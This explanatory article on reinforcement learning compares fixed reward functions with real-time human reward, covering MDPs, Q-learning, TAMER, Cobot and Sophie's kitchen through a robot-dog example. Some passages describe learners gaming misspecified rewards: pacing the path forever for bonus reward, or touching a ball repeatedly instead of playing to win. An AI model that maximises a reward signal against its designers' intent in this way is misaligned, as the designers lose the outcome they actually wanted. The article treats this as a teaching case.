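# Real-time human reward and fixed reward functions in reinforcement learning

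## Reward functions, policies and value in standard reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner here and the "agent" in most papers, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high total of numerical rewards. Engineers have used it for board games, robot control and self-driving cars. In the standard setting, a designer writes a reward function before training begins. This rule assigns a number to each combination of situation and action. In another setting, a person watches the learner and supplies the numbers live, and that feedback may not follow any fixed rule.

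One example can illustrate reward functions, policies and value. A robot dog must walk along a path to the door of a house without entering the garden. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, gave people a task of this kind with a virtual dog on a small grid of tiles. The smaller version here has four tiles in a row, with the door at tile 4 and the garden along one side. From tiles 1, 2 and 3 the dog can step forward, step back, or step sideways into the garden. (A step back from tile 1 leaves it on tile 1.) Reaching the door earns +10, entering the garden earns −5, and every other step earns 0. The walk ends when the dog reaches the door or enters the garden.

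### The Markov decision process

Such a set-up is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) specify an MDP by its states S, actions A, transition function T, reward function R, discount factor γ, and distribution D of starting states.

A state contains everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For the dog, the state is the tile number. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, uses a full lawn, where the state would be a pair of coordinates. The transition function T(s′|s,a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. On dry paving, a forward step from tile 2 always leads to tile 3, so T(3|2, forward) = 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action,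 not on the dog's earlier route.

The reward function R(s,a) gives the expected reward for taking action a in state s. Here, R(3, forward) = 10 and R(2, forward) = 0. The reward is an expected value because the same action in the same state can lead to different rewards. If the paving were wet and one forward step in ten slid into the garden, R(2, forward) would be 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. From here on, we assume the paving is dry.

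A policy, written π, is the learner's current rule for choosing actions. It can be deterministic ("always step forward") or assign probabilities to actions ("on tile 2, step forward half the time and into the garden the other half").

The learner's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards from now on with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a dog that walks straight from tile 1 to the door collects rewards of 0, 0 and 10, so its return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If it instead visits tiles 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, the +10 arrives two steps later and the return drops to 6.56.

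Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction might go on forever, and that it favours reaching goals sooner. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.9 looks ahead on the order of ten steps. The length of a step determines how many seconds this covers. In Murphy's example, with steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to about two seconds. Knox and Stone note that researchers rarely set γ below 0.9 when the reward comes from a pre-programmed function.

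### Value and advantage

The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the return one can expect from that state if the learner follows the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the learner first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the two obey a recursive relation, Bellman's equation. With certain transitions it reads

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γV(s′), and V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) over all actions a.

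This lets one work backwards from the door. Tile 3 is worth 10, because the next step earns 10 and ends the walk. Tile 2 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and tile 1 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The other actions follow in the same way:

| Tile | V | Q(forward) | Q(back) | Q(garden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.29 | −5 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 7.29 | −5 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 8.1 | −5 |

Reading off the largest Q in each row gives the best policy, which is to step forward everywhere.

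That answer depends on γ as well as on R. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so moving forward and moving back from tile 2 are both worth 0, and the dog would learn only to stay out of the garden. With γ = 1, both moves are worth 10, because a dog that steps back can still reach the door later for the same total reward. Murphy finds the same pattern in a similar row of five states, where the agent has no foresight at γ = 0, gets no short-term guidance at γ = 1, and prefers the shortest route at γ = 0.9.

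The advantage compares an action with what the policy would achieve on average from the same state:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose the dog is half-trained. On tile 2 it steps forward half the time and into the garden half the time, and on tile 3 it always steps forward. Then V(2) = 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2. Stepping forward has an advantage of 9 − 2 = +7, and stepping into the garden has an advantage of −5 − 2 = −7. Once training succeeds and the dog always steps forward, V(2) rises to 9, and the advantage of stepping forward falls to 9 − 9 = 0. The reward for the step is still 0, but its advantage has fallen because advantage compares the step with the dog's current policy, which has changed. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) show in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that, in general, an action's advantage shrinks to zero as the learner comes to choose it every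 time.

### Episodic and continuing tasks

The dog's walk is an episodic task. It ends in an absorbing state (here the door or the garden), and rewards from the next walk don't count towards its return. A continuing task has no such break, so all later reward counts, subject to discounting. The walk would become a continuing task if someone carried the dog back to tile 1 whenever it reached the door or the garden, and later rewards kept counting towards the same return. A dog that always steps forward would then earn +10 on every third step forever, and the value of tile 1 would rise from 8.1 to about 29.9.

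This can change which policy is best. If 2 is added to every reward, every policy in the continuing task gains the same amount, 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so their ranking doesn't change. In the episodic task, a policy gains only until the walk ends. Going through the door from tile 3 now gives a return of 12, while pacing up and down the path forever gives 20, so a learner that maximises its return will never go through the door.

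### How learners use the reward

A learner normally starts without knowing T or R and has to work from the rewards it receives. Value-based methods estimate V or Q and derive the policy from the estimates. The best known, Q-learning, makes a small correction after each step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here η is a learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. If every estimate starts at 0, η = 0.5, and the dog always walks straight to the door, the first walk changes only the estimate for the last step, raising Q(3, forward) from 0 to 5. On the second walk, Q(2, forward) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, and on the third, Q(1, forward) rises above 0. The effect of the reward at the door spreads backwards one tile per walk, and the estimates eventually settle at the values in the table, provided the dog also tries the other actions often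 enough.

Actor-critic methods keep two parts. The actor is the policy itself, with adjustable parameters, and the critic estimates V for that policy. After each step the critic computes the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which measures how much better or worse the step turned out than the critic had estimated. The actor then makes the action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative. For the half-trained dog on tile 2, a forward step gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = +7 and a step into the garden gives −5 + 0 − 2 = −7. These are exactly the advantages computed above. More generally, when the critic's estimates are right, δ equals the advantage on average, and MacGlashan and colleagues build on this fact. So an actor-critic learner takes in rewards but changes its policy in proportion to estimated advantages.

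### What "fixed" commits one to

Calling the source of the numbers a fixed reward function amounts to five commitments.

1. The expected number depends only on the current state and action. Noise around a fixed mean is harmless: a faulty door sensor that pays 8 or 12 on a coin toss still has R(3, forward) = 10, and the learner averages the noise away. A payment that depends on how the dog reached tile 3 is a different matter, unless the state records the route. Murphy cites an example from the video game Minecraft, where the instruction is to shear a sheep for its wool. A single frame may not show whether the player has done so, and the researchers therefore used a reward model that looks at the last several frames.

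2. The rule does not change over time. A forward step from tile 2 has the same expected reward on the first walk and on the thousandth. Q-learning relies on this when it blends old and new rewards into one estimate, which makes sense only if they are samples of the same thing.

3. The number does not depend on the learner's policy. A clumsy dog and a well-trained one receive the same reward for the same step. Within one training run, a breach of this would look like drift over time, because the policy changes as training proceeds; to detect it one has to compare learners with different habits taking the same step. Advantages fail this condition, as the fall from +7 to 0 showed, even when the rewards behind them are perfectly fixed.

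4. The learner cannot alter the rule. It can change which rewards it gets by going somewhere else, which is the whole point of learning, and it may even know the rule in full. But it has no action that rewires the door sensor so that tile 1 pays +10.

5. The sum of the numbers, discounted as specified, is what the designer wants maximised.

The first four describe where the numbers come from, while the fifth concerns what someone means by them, which cannot be determined from the reward function alone.

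### The learning objective and the task objective

Knox and Stone distinguish the learning objective from the task objective, a distinction that the fifth commitment tends to hide. The learning objective is what the algorithm maximises, normally the expected return. The task objective is what the person wants done. They call a policy "MDP optimal" if it maximises the return and "task optimal" if it does best by the person's own standard. The dog that paces the path forever for +2 a step is MDP optimal but not task optimal, because it never reaches its owner at the door. Murphy gives an example from robot football, in which a designer adds a reward for touching the ball and the player may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. In both cases, the more effectively the learner maximises the reward, the further it gets from the task.

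Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis bears on whether a designer could always avoid this by choosing better numbers. It holds that any goal can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. If the goal is for the learner to follow one particular deterministic policy, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives an easy construction, which is to reward the action that policy would take with +1 and any other action with −1. This works in a task that never ends, since no policy can do better than +1 on every step. In an episodic task it needs checking, because a wrong step that receives −1 might lead to a longer run of +1s before the end.

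Goals are often less specific than a policy, though. An owner may care about how the whole walk goes and leave the steps to the dog. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) therefore starts from preferences over whole histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between them. The four classical axioms of expected utility require that any two options are comparable, that preferences have no cycles, that mixing both options with the same third one doesn't change which is preferred, and that for any three ranked options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. If the preferences satisfy these axioms, each history h has a utility u(h). One could then define the reward for a step as the utility it adds, but that number may depend on everything that came before, so computing it can require a complete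 memory.

For a reward that depends only on the latest step, they need a fifth axiom. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by some factor γ(t) from 0 to 1. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when utility takes the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is the history h with step t in front. This is a discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Consider an owner who wants the dog indoors unless the first tile was muddy, in which case it should stay out. A muddy first step reverses the preference between going in and staying out, and no factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference. The goal is perfectly sensible, and no reward on the latest step can express it unless later observations also show that the paws are dirty.

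*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that, under the classical axioms, a goal written as reward cannot contain things that are incomparable or share no common measure. Giving the dog +10 for arriving and −5 for a trip into the flowers makes one trip weigh half as much as one arrival. If the owner thinks the two cannot be traded at any rate, no pair of numbers can express that view.

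None of this is much of an obstacle for a dog on four tiles, since a suitable reward function exists and took one line to state. On larger tasks, a suitable function is hard to find. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) says that writing a reward that reflects what people prefer is still largely a job for experts. It proposes starting with a plain-language description of the task, deriving measurable outcomes from it, and keeping a small set of them as reward terms. The method then sets the weights of those terms by asking someone, possibly a human expert, which trade-offs they prefer. The finished function is fixed in all the ways listed above, but its weights come from a person's answers.

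## What a real-time human reward signal is

A person can also supply the rewards directly while the learner is acting. Suppose the robot dog has no sensor at the door or in the garden. Its owner stands beside the path with a two-button remote control that sends +1 or −1, and the dog adjusts its policy after each press, before its next step. Real-time human reward consists of time-stamped numbers like these, which a trainer gives while watching the learner and which the learner uses while it is still acting.

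In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) describe a learner that observes states, chooses actions, and occasionally receives positive or negative numbers that correlate with the trainer's opinion of its recent steps. From these numbers, the learner has to find a policy that does well on a measure the trainer understands. They write this setting as MDP\R, an MDP without a reward function.

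When an owner trains a dog by pressing a button, each press has a time but doesn't identify the step it refers to. Most steps get no press. The dog also learns from each press, so the owner is judging a slightly different dog every time.

### How it differs from other kinds of feedback

A programmed reward function gives a reward at every step, but those rewards often carry little information until the end of the task. In a typical chess set-up, every move earns 0 until the game is over, when a win earns +1 and a loss −1, and the learner has to work out which move lost the game. A person watching can disapprove of the blunder at once, because they can see what it will lead to. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe programmed reward as poor in information but flawless by definition, since it determines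 which behaviour counts as optimal. Human reward is rich in information but flawed: people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. For the dog's first step along the path, the fixed reward function gives 0, whereas the owner may well press +1.

With demonstrations, the trainer performs the task and the learner copies the recorded states and actions. With real-time reward, the trainer only needs to judge the learner's behavior reasonably well. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare this with a sports coach who can't match the athlete but whose comments still help. The drawback is that a dog given −1 for stepping into the garden still has to find out what it should have done instead.

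Comparisons of recorded behaviour are more similar to real-time reward. In a well-known method that Zhang and colleagues describe, people watch two clips, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. A program fits a reward function under which the preferred clips tend to have higher total reward, and the learner then trains on that function. The method can work with feedback on as little as 1% of the learner's actions. As with real-time reward, people may give this feedback during training. The difference is that each answer is already linked to specific clips, so it doesn't matter whether the person takes one second or ten to reply. If developers collect all the comparisons before training starts, the people answering also never see the effect of their answers.

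Finally, a designer can add human reward to a programmed reward. The owner's presses are still real-time human reward, but the sum is not, and the owner no longer fully controls it. If the dog's program subtracts 5 for entering the garden and the owner presses +1 to send it in after a ball, the dog receives −4 and learns to stay out.

### Borderline cases

Silence, when the trainer gives no number, is the most common case and probably the most awkward, because the learner's designer must decide what it means. Suppose the owner praises the forward step from tile 2 on each of the first ten walks and then, satisfied, presses nothing on the next thirty. A learner that counts silence as 0 computes an average of 0.25 for that step, while one that skips silent steps still has an average of 1.

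What silence means depends on the trainer. Zhang and colleagues report work by Loftin and colleagues (2016) in which some trainers rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, so their silence suggests a mistake. Others mostly punished, so their silence suggests approval. Zhang and colleagues also report that Cederborg and colleagues (2015) could change what silence meant by telling trainers how the learner would interpret it, and that the learner did well only if it interpreted silence that way. Silence is therefore evidence about the trainer's opinion, and it becomes a reward only if someone else adds a rule that makes it one.

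Facial expressions are an attractive source of reward because people tire of pressing buttons. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, train a learner to play a version of the video game Mario. They filmed the visitors' faces and told some of them that smiles and frowns would count as reward. Only the keypresses trained the learner, because reading faces accurately enough in real time was too hard in a museum. The filmed expressions were reactions to the learner's behaviour, but they don't meet the definition because they weren't used as reward. The researchers later trained a model to predict each person's keypresses from their face, and in a simulation a learner could learn from those predictions alone.

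A face can supply real-time human reward if a program converts its expressions into numbers quickly enough. Li and colleagues describe an earlier system, by Veeriah and colleagues, that adapted to a user's expressions as it chose a grip, though the evidence came from a single practised user. It matters little whether an expression is deliberate, but it does matter whether it concerns the learner, since a trainer may also frown at a noise in the next room. Telling people that their faces would count made them exaggerate, which made the predictions more accurate but the expressions less spontaneous.

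Real-time human reward can also come from brain signals. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and a person who notices an error tends to produce a recognisable response. Zhang and colleagues list EEG among the sources from which researchers have inferred feedback, in one case for simulated robot navigation. If a decoder turns the error response into −1 while the robot is still moving, and the robot learns from it, the signal counts as real-time human reward even if the person didn't decide to give it. The decoder's mistakes become part of the reward, and they are harmless noise only if they don't depend on anything missing from the learner's state, such as how tired the person is.

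When a programmer accepts an edit proposed by an AI coding assistant, the acceptance happens at a known time, concerns an identifiable action, and is easily converted to a reward of 1. If the company stores it and uses it months later to train another version, it is logged feedback. If the company uses it to update the assistant while that assistant is still proposing edits, it meets the definition of a real-time human reward signal, though the trainer is now a crowd of users who never see the whole course of training. However, the programmer accepts an edit to get code rather than to rate the assistant, and may accept a poor one because fixing it is quicker than starting again.

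### Cobot

The early systems mostly treated human feedback as ordinary reward and passed it to a standard algorithm. Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, an online text world whose Living Room usually held five to twenty people. In *Cobot* (2000), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues had it choose one of nine actions every few minutes. It could propose a topic of conversation, introduce two users, comment on the mood of the room or say nothing. It could also start a roll call, a local word game in which users take turns agreeing with some sentiment, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky.

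Any user could reward or punish Cobot by typing a command. A hug counted as a weaker reward and a spanking as a weaker punishment. These signals seem to have suited the setting, since Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) mention in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* that users had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from them.

Cobot's actions were minutes apart, so assigning credit was simple. Any feedback that arrived before the next action counted towards the latest one. But Cobot also answered people who spoke to it, and users sometimes meant their feedback for those answers, which were unrelated to the nine actions. Cobot kept separate value estimates for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was present, partly so that a few keen trainers wouldn't determine all its behaviour.

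Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, so at most about one action in twenty drew a response. Of those users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and for most users the learned policy stayed close to random. Learning worked for the few who were both persistent and consistent. "User M" gave feedback 594 times and clearly liked roll calls, and the policy learned for User M chose them with probability 0.99. "User S" gave feedback only 69 times, but the probability of social commentary still rose to 0.38, compared with 0.11 under random choice.

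Yet Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. With a fixed reward function, that would normally mean that learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues give two other explanations. One is that users' tastes changed, since novelty counts for a lot in LambdaMOO and an amusing routine can become irritating. The other is that users stopped responding once Cobot behaved as they wished. Users M and S are good evidence for the second, because both gave less feedback over time even as Cobot matched their preferences. Because reward can fall while behaviour improves, the researchers had to judge success by comparing each user's feedback with the policy that Cobot had learned for them.

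### Sophie's kitchen

Cobot's users were volunteers with no set task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied trainers in a more controlled setting. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The task has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each.

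Participants used the mouse to send a reward from −1 to +1 at any moment while Sophie kept moving. They could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, but the algorithm treated these rewards like any others. The algorithm was the Q-learning rule from the previous section, with η = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. The program also gave a reward of −1 for disasters, such as putting the eggs in the oven, so Sophie received both human and programmed rewards. All but one participant succeeded.

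There was a good deal of miscommunication despite this success. The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many people used them to suggest what Sophie should do next. Eight participants gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used. The clearest evidence was that 15 of the 18 people praised the empty bowl or the empty tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing the shelf. Leaving them there was no part of baking a cake, so the praise could only be a hint to use them.

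Q-learning cannot represent a hint. Suppose every estimate is 0, Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf, and the trainer sends +1 to the bowl to mean "pick this up". The update raises the value of putting down the spoon by 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and does not change the value of picking up the bowl. Seventeen people still succeeded, which suggests that the rest of their feedback outweighed such errors or that they noticed the problem. Several told the researchers that object rewards "didn't seem to work", and many people used them less as training went on.

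People's rewards were also mostly positive (69.8% on average). Most participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or that they gave up on punishment because she didn't visibly react to it, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

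Feedback became more frequent over the first three quarters of training, whereas feedback to Cobot declined. Participants said in interviews that they gave more once they realised it was helping. They also spent one session on a task with a clear end and earned $5 to $10 depending on how well Sophie did, so the two findings needn't conflict. But it would be a mistake to design systems on the assumption that human feedback always fades.

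Thomaz and Breazeal then tested versions of the game that gave people other ways to communicate, and published the results together in 2008. One version had a separate control for guidance, which steered Sophie towards an object before she chose her next action. Others let trainers send general encouragement separately, made Sophie look back and forth between objects when she was undecided, or had her undo her last action after a punishment. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a learner designed around these habits learned faster. *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers*, by Cederborg and colleagues, reports that a separate button for encouragement made people less likely to use the evaluation channel for it, which brought their rewards closer to what the algorithm assumed.

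### The prosthetic arm

Electrical signals in the wearer's muscles control powered artificial arms, and someone has to calibrate how those signals map to movement. Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), tried to replace this calibration with approval and disapproval. They used a simulated arm with a moving elbow and wrist, and muscle signals recorded from one able-bodied person who reached, relaxed and pulled back at ten-second intervals. The learner was an actor-critic with γ = 0.99 that updated after every 5 milliseconds of recorded data.

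Pilarski and colleagues first trained the arm with a programmed reward of +1 when both joints were within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of their targets and −0.5 otherwise. In a second experiment, a person watched the arm with the target position drawn over it and pressed keys that gave a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. The reward was 0 when the person pressed nothing. After 300,000 steps and less than ten minutes of the person's attention, the arm followed its targets for most of the test, on both the training muscle data and new data. It held some positions slightly off target, which the researchers attribute largely to what the trainer had been willing to accept.

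A person takes a good fraction of a second to react, and the arm takes dozens of steps in that time. Pilarski and colleagues spread the reward from each press over later steps, with each step receiving a hundredth of the previous step's reward until the remainder was negligible. They found that the policy didn't settle without this. But this spreads reward forwards from the press, and the trainer was judging behaviour that came before it. The algorithm did pass some credit backwards through an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent states and actions. The trace kept only 30% of its strength per step, however, so almost nothing was left after 0.2 seconds, or 40 steps. The method probably worked anyway because the task was slow. The arm was supposed to hold each position for several seconds, so it was usually still in much the same state when the press arrived.

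These three systems show that ordinary reinforcement learning can work with human reward when the trainer is consistent and presses during or close to the right behaviour. Pilarski and colleagues warn that prolonged inconsistency could undo a good policy, because surprising rewards make their learner explore again. Faster tasks need a better way to handle the delay between a behaviour and the trainer's press.

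### TAMER

Knox and Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2008 and developed it in their 2009 paper. The method relies on the observation that an attentive trainer has already considered the consequences of an action. If a dog's owner presses +1 because a step brings the dog closer to the door, the dog can learn that the step was good before it reaches the door. Knox and Stone therefore treat each press as a label on recent behaviour and fit a model to predict the labels.

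1. It checks for a press since the last step. If there is none, it leaves the model alone, since the trainer may be distracted or may have finished.

2. If there is a press of value h, it assigns each recent step t a credit c_t, the probability that the press was about that step. The probabilities come from an assumed distribution of reaction times and add up to 1.

3. It compares h with what the model would have predicted. In the simplest version the model is linear, Ĥ(s,a) = w·f(s,a), where f(s,a) is a list of features describing the state and action and w is a list of weights. The credit-weighted features are x = Σ c_t f(s_t,a_t), the prediction is w·x, and the correction is

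   w ← w + η(h − w·x)x.

4. It takes the action with the highest predicted feedback Ĥ(s,a) in the current state. It doesn't add up predicted feedback from later steps, which amounts to a discount factor of zero.

The model only has to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would, even if it gets the size of the trainer's feedback wrong. The learner usually doesn't need to experiment at random either. If the trainer keeps punishing a bad action, the feedback the model predicts for it will eventually fall below that for another action, which the learner will then try. This fails when there is a good action the trainer doesn't know about.

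### Spreading one press over several actions

Suppose the dog takes four steps a second and a press arrives between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds after its target, with every delay in that range equally likely. The dog steps forward from tile 2, steps back from tile 3 by mistake, and steps forward from tile 2 again. It has just started forward from tile 3 when the owner's −1 arrives. A step's credit is the fraction of the 0.6-second window that it occupies.

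| Step | Seconds before the press | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from 2 | 0.85 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Back from 3 | 0.60 to 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Forward from 2 | 0.35 to 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Forward from 3 | 0.10 to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The step the owner meant gets the largest single share of the blame. But the dog stepped forward from tile 2 twice, and those two steps together get 0.58. If each combination of tile and action has its own weight, all weights start at 0, and η = 0.5, the press lowers the prediction to −0.21 for stepping back from tile 3 and to −0.29 for stepping forward from tile 2. For now, the dog has learned roughly the wrong lesson, and on tile 2 it will prefer actions it hasn't tried.

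Further presses can correct this, because the wrongly blamed step also occurs alongside good steps. If the dog later walks straight to the door and the owner presses +1 a tenth of a second after it arrives, the steps from tiles 1, 2 and 3 receive credits of 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25. After two such walks, the prediction for stepping forward from tile 2 would rise from −0.29 to +0.14, while the prediction for stepping back from tile 3 would stay at −0.21. The method thus relies on mistakes and good steps occurring in different combinations. It also assumes that each press concerns exactly one step. Knox and Stone admit that this will sometimes be false, but they expect spreading the credit over several steps to limit the harm.

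The assumed distribution can take other shapes. Knox and Stone illustrate one with a peak and a long tail, and they always rule out delays under 0.2 seconds because people can't react that fast. When actions are several seconds apart, no distribution is needed, and the press can be credited entirely to the latest action.

### What TAMER achieved

Knox and Stone tested both situations. Tetris is slow if the final placement of a piece counts as a single action, so their trainers could judge each placement separately. Nine people trained learners in two practice runs and a third that counted. By the third game, these learners cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. An earlier method that learned from the game's own reward cleared 5 lines at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Programmed reward did far better when given enough time. A genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines per game,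 but it needed 3,000 games and had learned nothing by game 500. Most of the trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the play further.

Their other task was mountain car, a standard test in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, so the researchers spread the credit for each press evenly over the period from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds before it, which covers parts of three or four actions. Nineteen people trained the car. The researchers compared the results with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning, which received −1 per time step until the car reached the top. On average, the human-trained cars beat a version of Sarsa(λ) tuned for fast learning. They also beat a version tuned for performance over twenty attempts, but only for the first five attempts,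 after which the two were about level. The cars trained by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than this second version.

These scores all come from a programmed reward that the experimenters had explained to the trainers but the learner never received. This is a sensible way to test whether people can teach a known task, but it doesn't show how well the method works when nobody has written down the trainer's aim, which is when people would most want to use it.

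### Combining the two signals

Agents learned faster at first from human reward but performed better in the end with programmed reward, so Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, compared two ways of combining them. The first added the predicted human feedback to the programmed reward, R′ = R + kĤ, and trained Sarsa(λ) on the total. The second left the programmed reward unchanged and used the prediction only to choose actions, picking the action with the highest Q(s,a) + kĤ(s,a). The weight k was larger in states similar to those where the trainer had recently given feedback, and it faded afterwards.

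Two of the researchers acted as trainers. They began at the start of learning, after 20 attempts or after 60, and stopped ten attempts later, while the learner continued to 500. Using predicted human feedback to bias the choice of action beat Sarsa(λ) alone at every starting point. Adding the same predictions to the reward also helped at first, but performance collapsed within 50 attempts of the trainer stopping and took about 100 more to recover. Knox and colleagues link the collapse to the way Sarsa(λ) spreads rewards backwards through its value estimates. The feedback therefore worked better as advice about the next action than as a quantity to accumulate. This counts against the idea that human feedback is simply more reward of the usual kind, though the experiment had only two expert trainers and one task.

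### Deep TAMER

The 2009 experiments relied on features that the researchers had chosen by hand. A learner that gets only screen images has thousands of pixels to interpret, and a few minutes of button presses aren't enough to train a large neural network to do that from scratch. Deep TAMER, which Warnell and colleagues published in 2018, splits the training into two stages. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the researchers first train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into short codes and reconstruct them. This stage requires no human feedback. The button presses then only have to teach the system to predict the trainer's feedback from the code and an action. The learner also stores past presses in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly, so that it learns more from each one.

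The researchers tested Deep TAMER on the Atari game Bowling, where the trained learners played better than the people who had trained them. This fits the comparison with a sports coach and suggests that a trainer's skill at the game doesn't limit what they can teach, though their skill at giving feedback may. Using the replay buffer to train on a press from several minutes ago assumes that the trainer would still give the same feedback for the same action now. Knox and Stone had suspected in 2009 that this is often untrue, because trainers expect more as the learner improves.

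## When human feedback equals a fixed reward function, and how far it can depart

A trainer's feedback can depend on much more than the current state and action. In the most general case, it depends on everything that has happened so far:

f = F(h),

where h is the history up to and including the step in question, with every state, action and press. F can be random, since a person may respond differently to identical histories. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) defines a decision process of nearly this form, in which the reward can depend on the entire sequence of states and actions.

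The length of the history gives the time. The history and any random numbers the learner drew also determine the learner's policy, because the learner computed its policy from them. The history doesn't include what happens to the trainer elsewhere, such as a bad night's sleep.

A fixed reward function is the special case in which

E[F(h)] = R(s,a) for every history h that ends with action a in state s.

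If the owner's feedback for a step depends on what the dog did before it, averaging that feedback doesn't give a fixed reward function, because the average can change with the dog's habits. Suppose the owner presses +1 when the dog steps forward from tile 2 after coming straight from tile 1, and −1 when it steps forward after retreating from tile 3. If half of the dog's forward steps from tile 2 follow a retreat, the average press is 0. Once the dog stops retreating, the average is +1.

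The equation does not establish whether the trainer wants the sum of the numbers maximised, which MacGlashan and colleagues also require before treating feedback as a reward function. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only when someone specifies how rewards combine over time and which preferences the totals express. An owner who presses +1 to mean "yes, like that" has not specified either of these.

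### Noise and drift

Feedback can depart from the special case to different degrees, and researchers have developed a separate theory for each.

| Expected feedback | Departure | Theory | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(s,a) | Noise only | Standard reinforcement learning | More samples |
| R_t(s,a) | Drift over time | Online and non-stationary decision processes | The learner must keep tracking a moving target |
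| R(s,a,π) | Dependence on the policy | Performative reinforcement learning | The best policy on today's feedback may be poor once adopted |
| F(h) | Dependence on earlier history | Policy regret | Learning can be impossible if the trainer never forgets |

Noise in the feedback only increases the number of samples the learner needs. Suppose the owner approves of a step but is careless with the remote control, and presses +1 seven times in ten and −1 otherwise. The expected feedback is then 0.4. To estimate it to within 0.1 (two standard errors), the learner needs about 336 presses, which is a lot to ask of a person. Halving that margin takes four times as many.

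With drift, the average reward changes for reasons unrelated to the dog, as when the owner starts to prefer shorter walks in winter. No single policy is best throughout, so Murphy describes dynamic regret, the reward a learner misses by not always following the policy that is best at the time. How small this regret can be depends on the variation budget, the sum of the changes in rewards and transitions from one episode to the next. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) uses such a budget for problems with a single state. The averages may change any number of times, and a slow change over the whole run can use up the same budget as a few large changes near the start. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to full decision processes.

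*Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that some loss is unavoidable, with a lower bound that grows as M^(2/3)·B^(1/3), where M is the number of episodes and B the budget. Leaving out constants, a budget of 1 over 1,000 walks gives a lower bound of 100 on the total loss, or 0.1 per walk. With the same budget over 8,000 walks, the bound falls to 0.05 per walk. But if the owner's taste keeps changing at the same pace, the budget grows with the number of walks and the bound per walk doesn't shrink.

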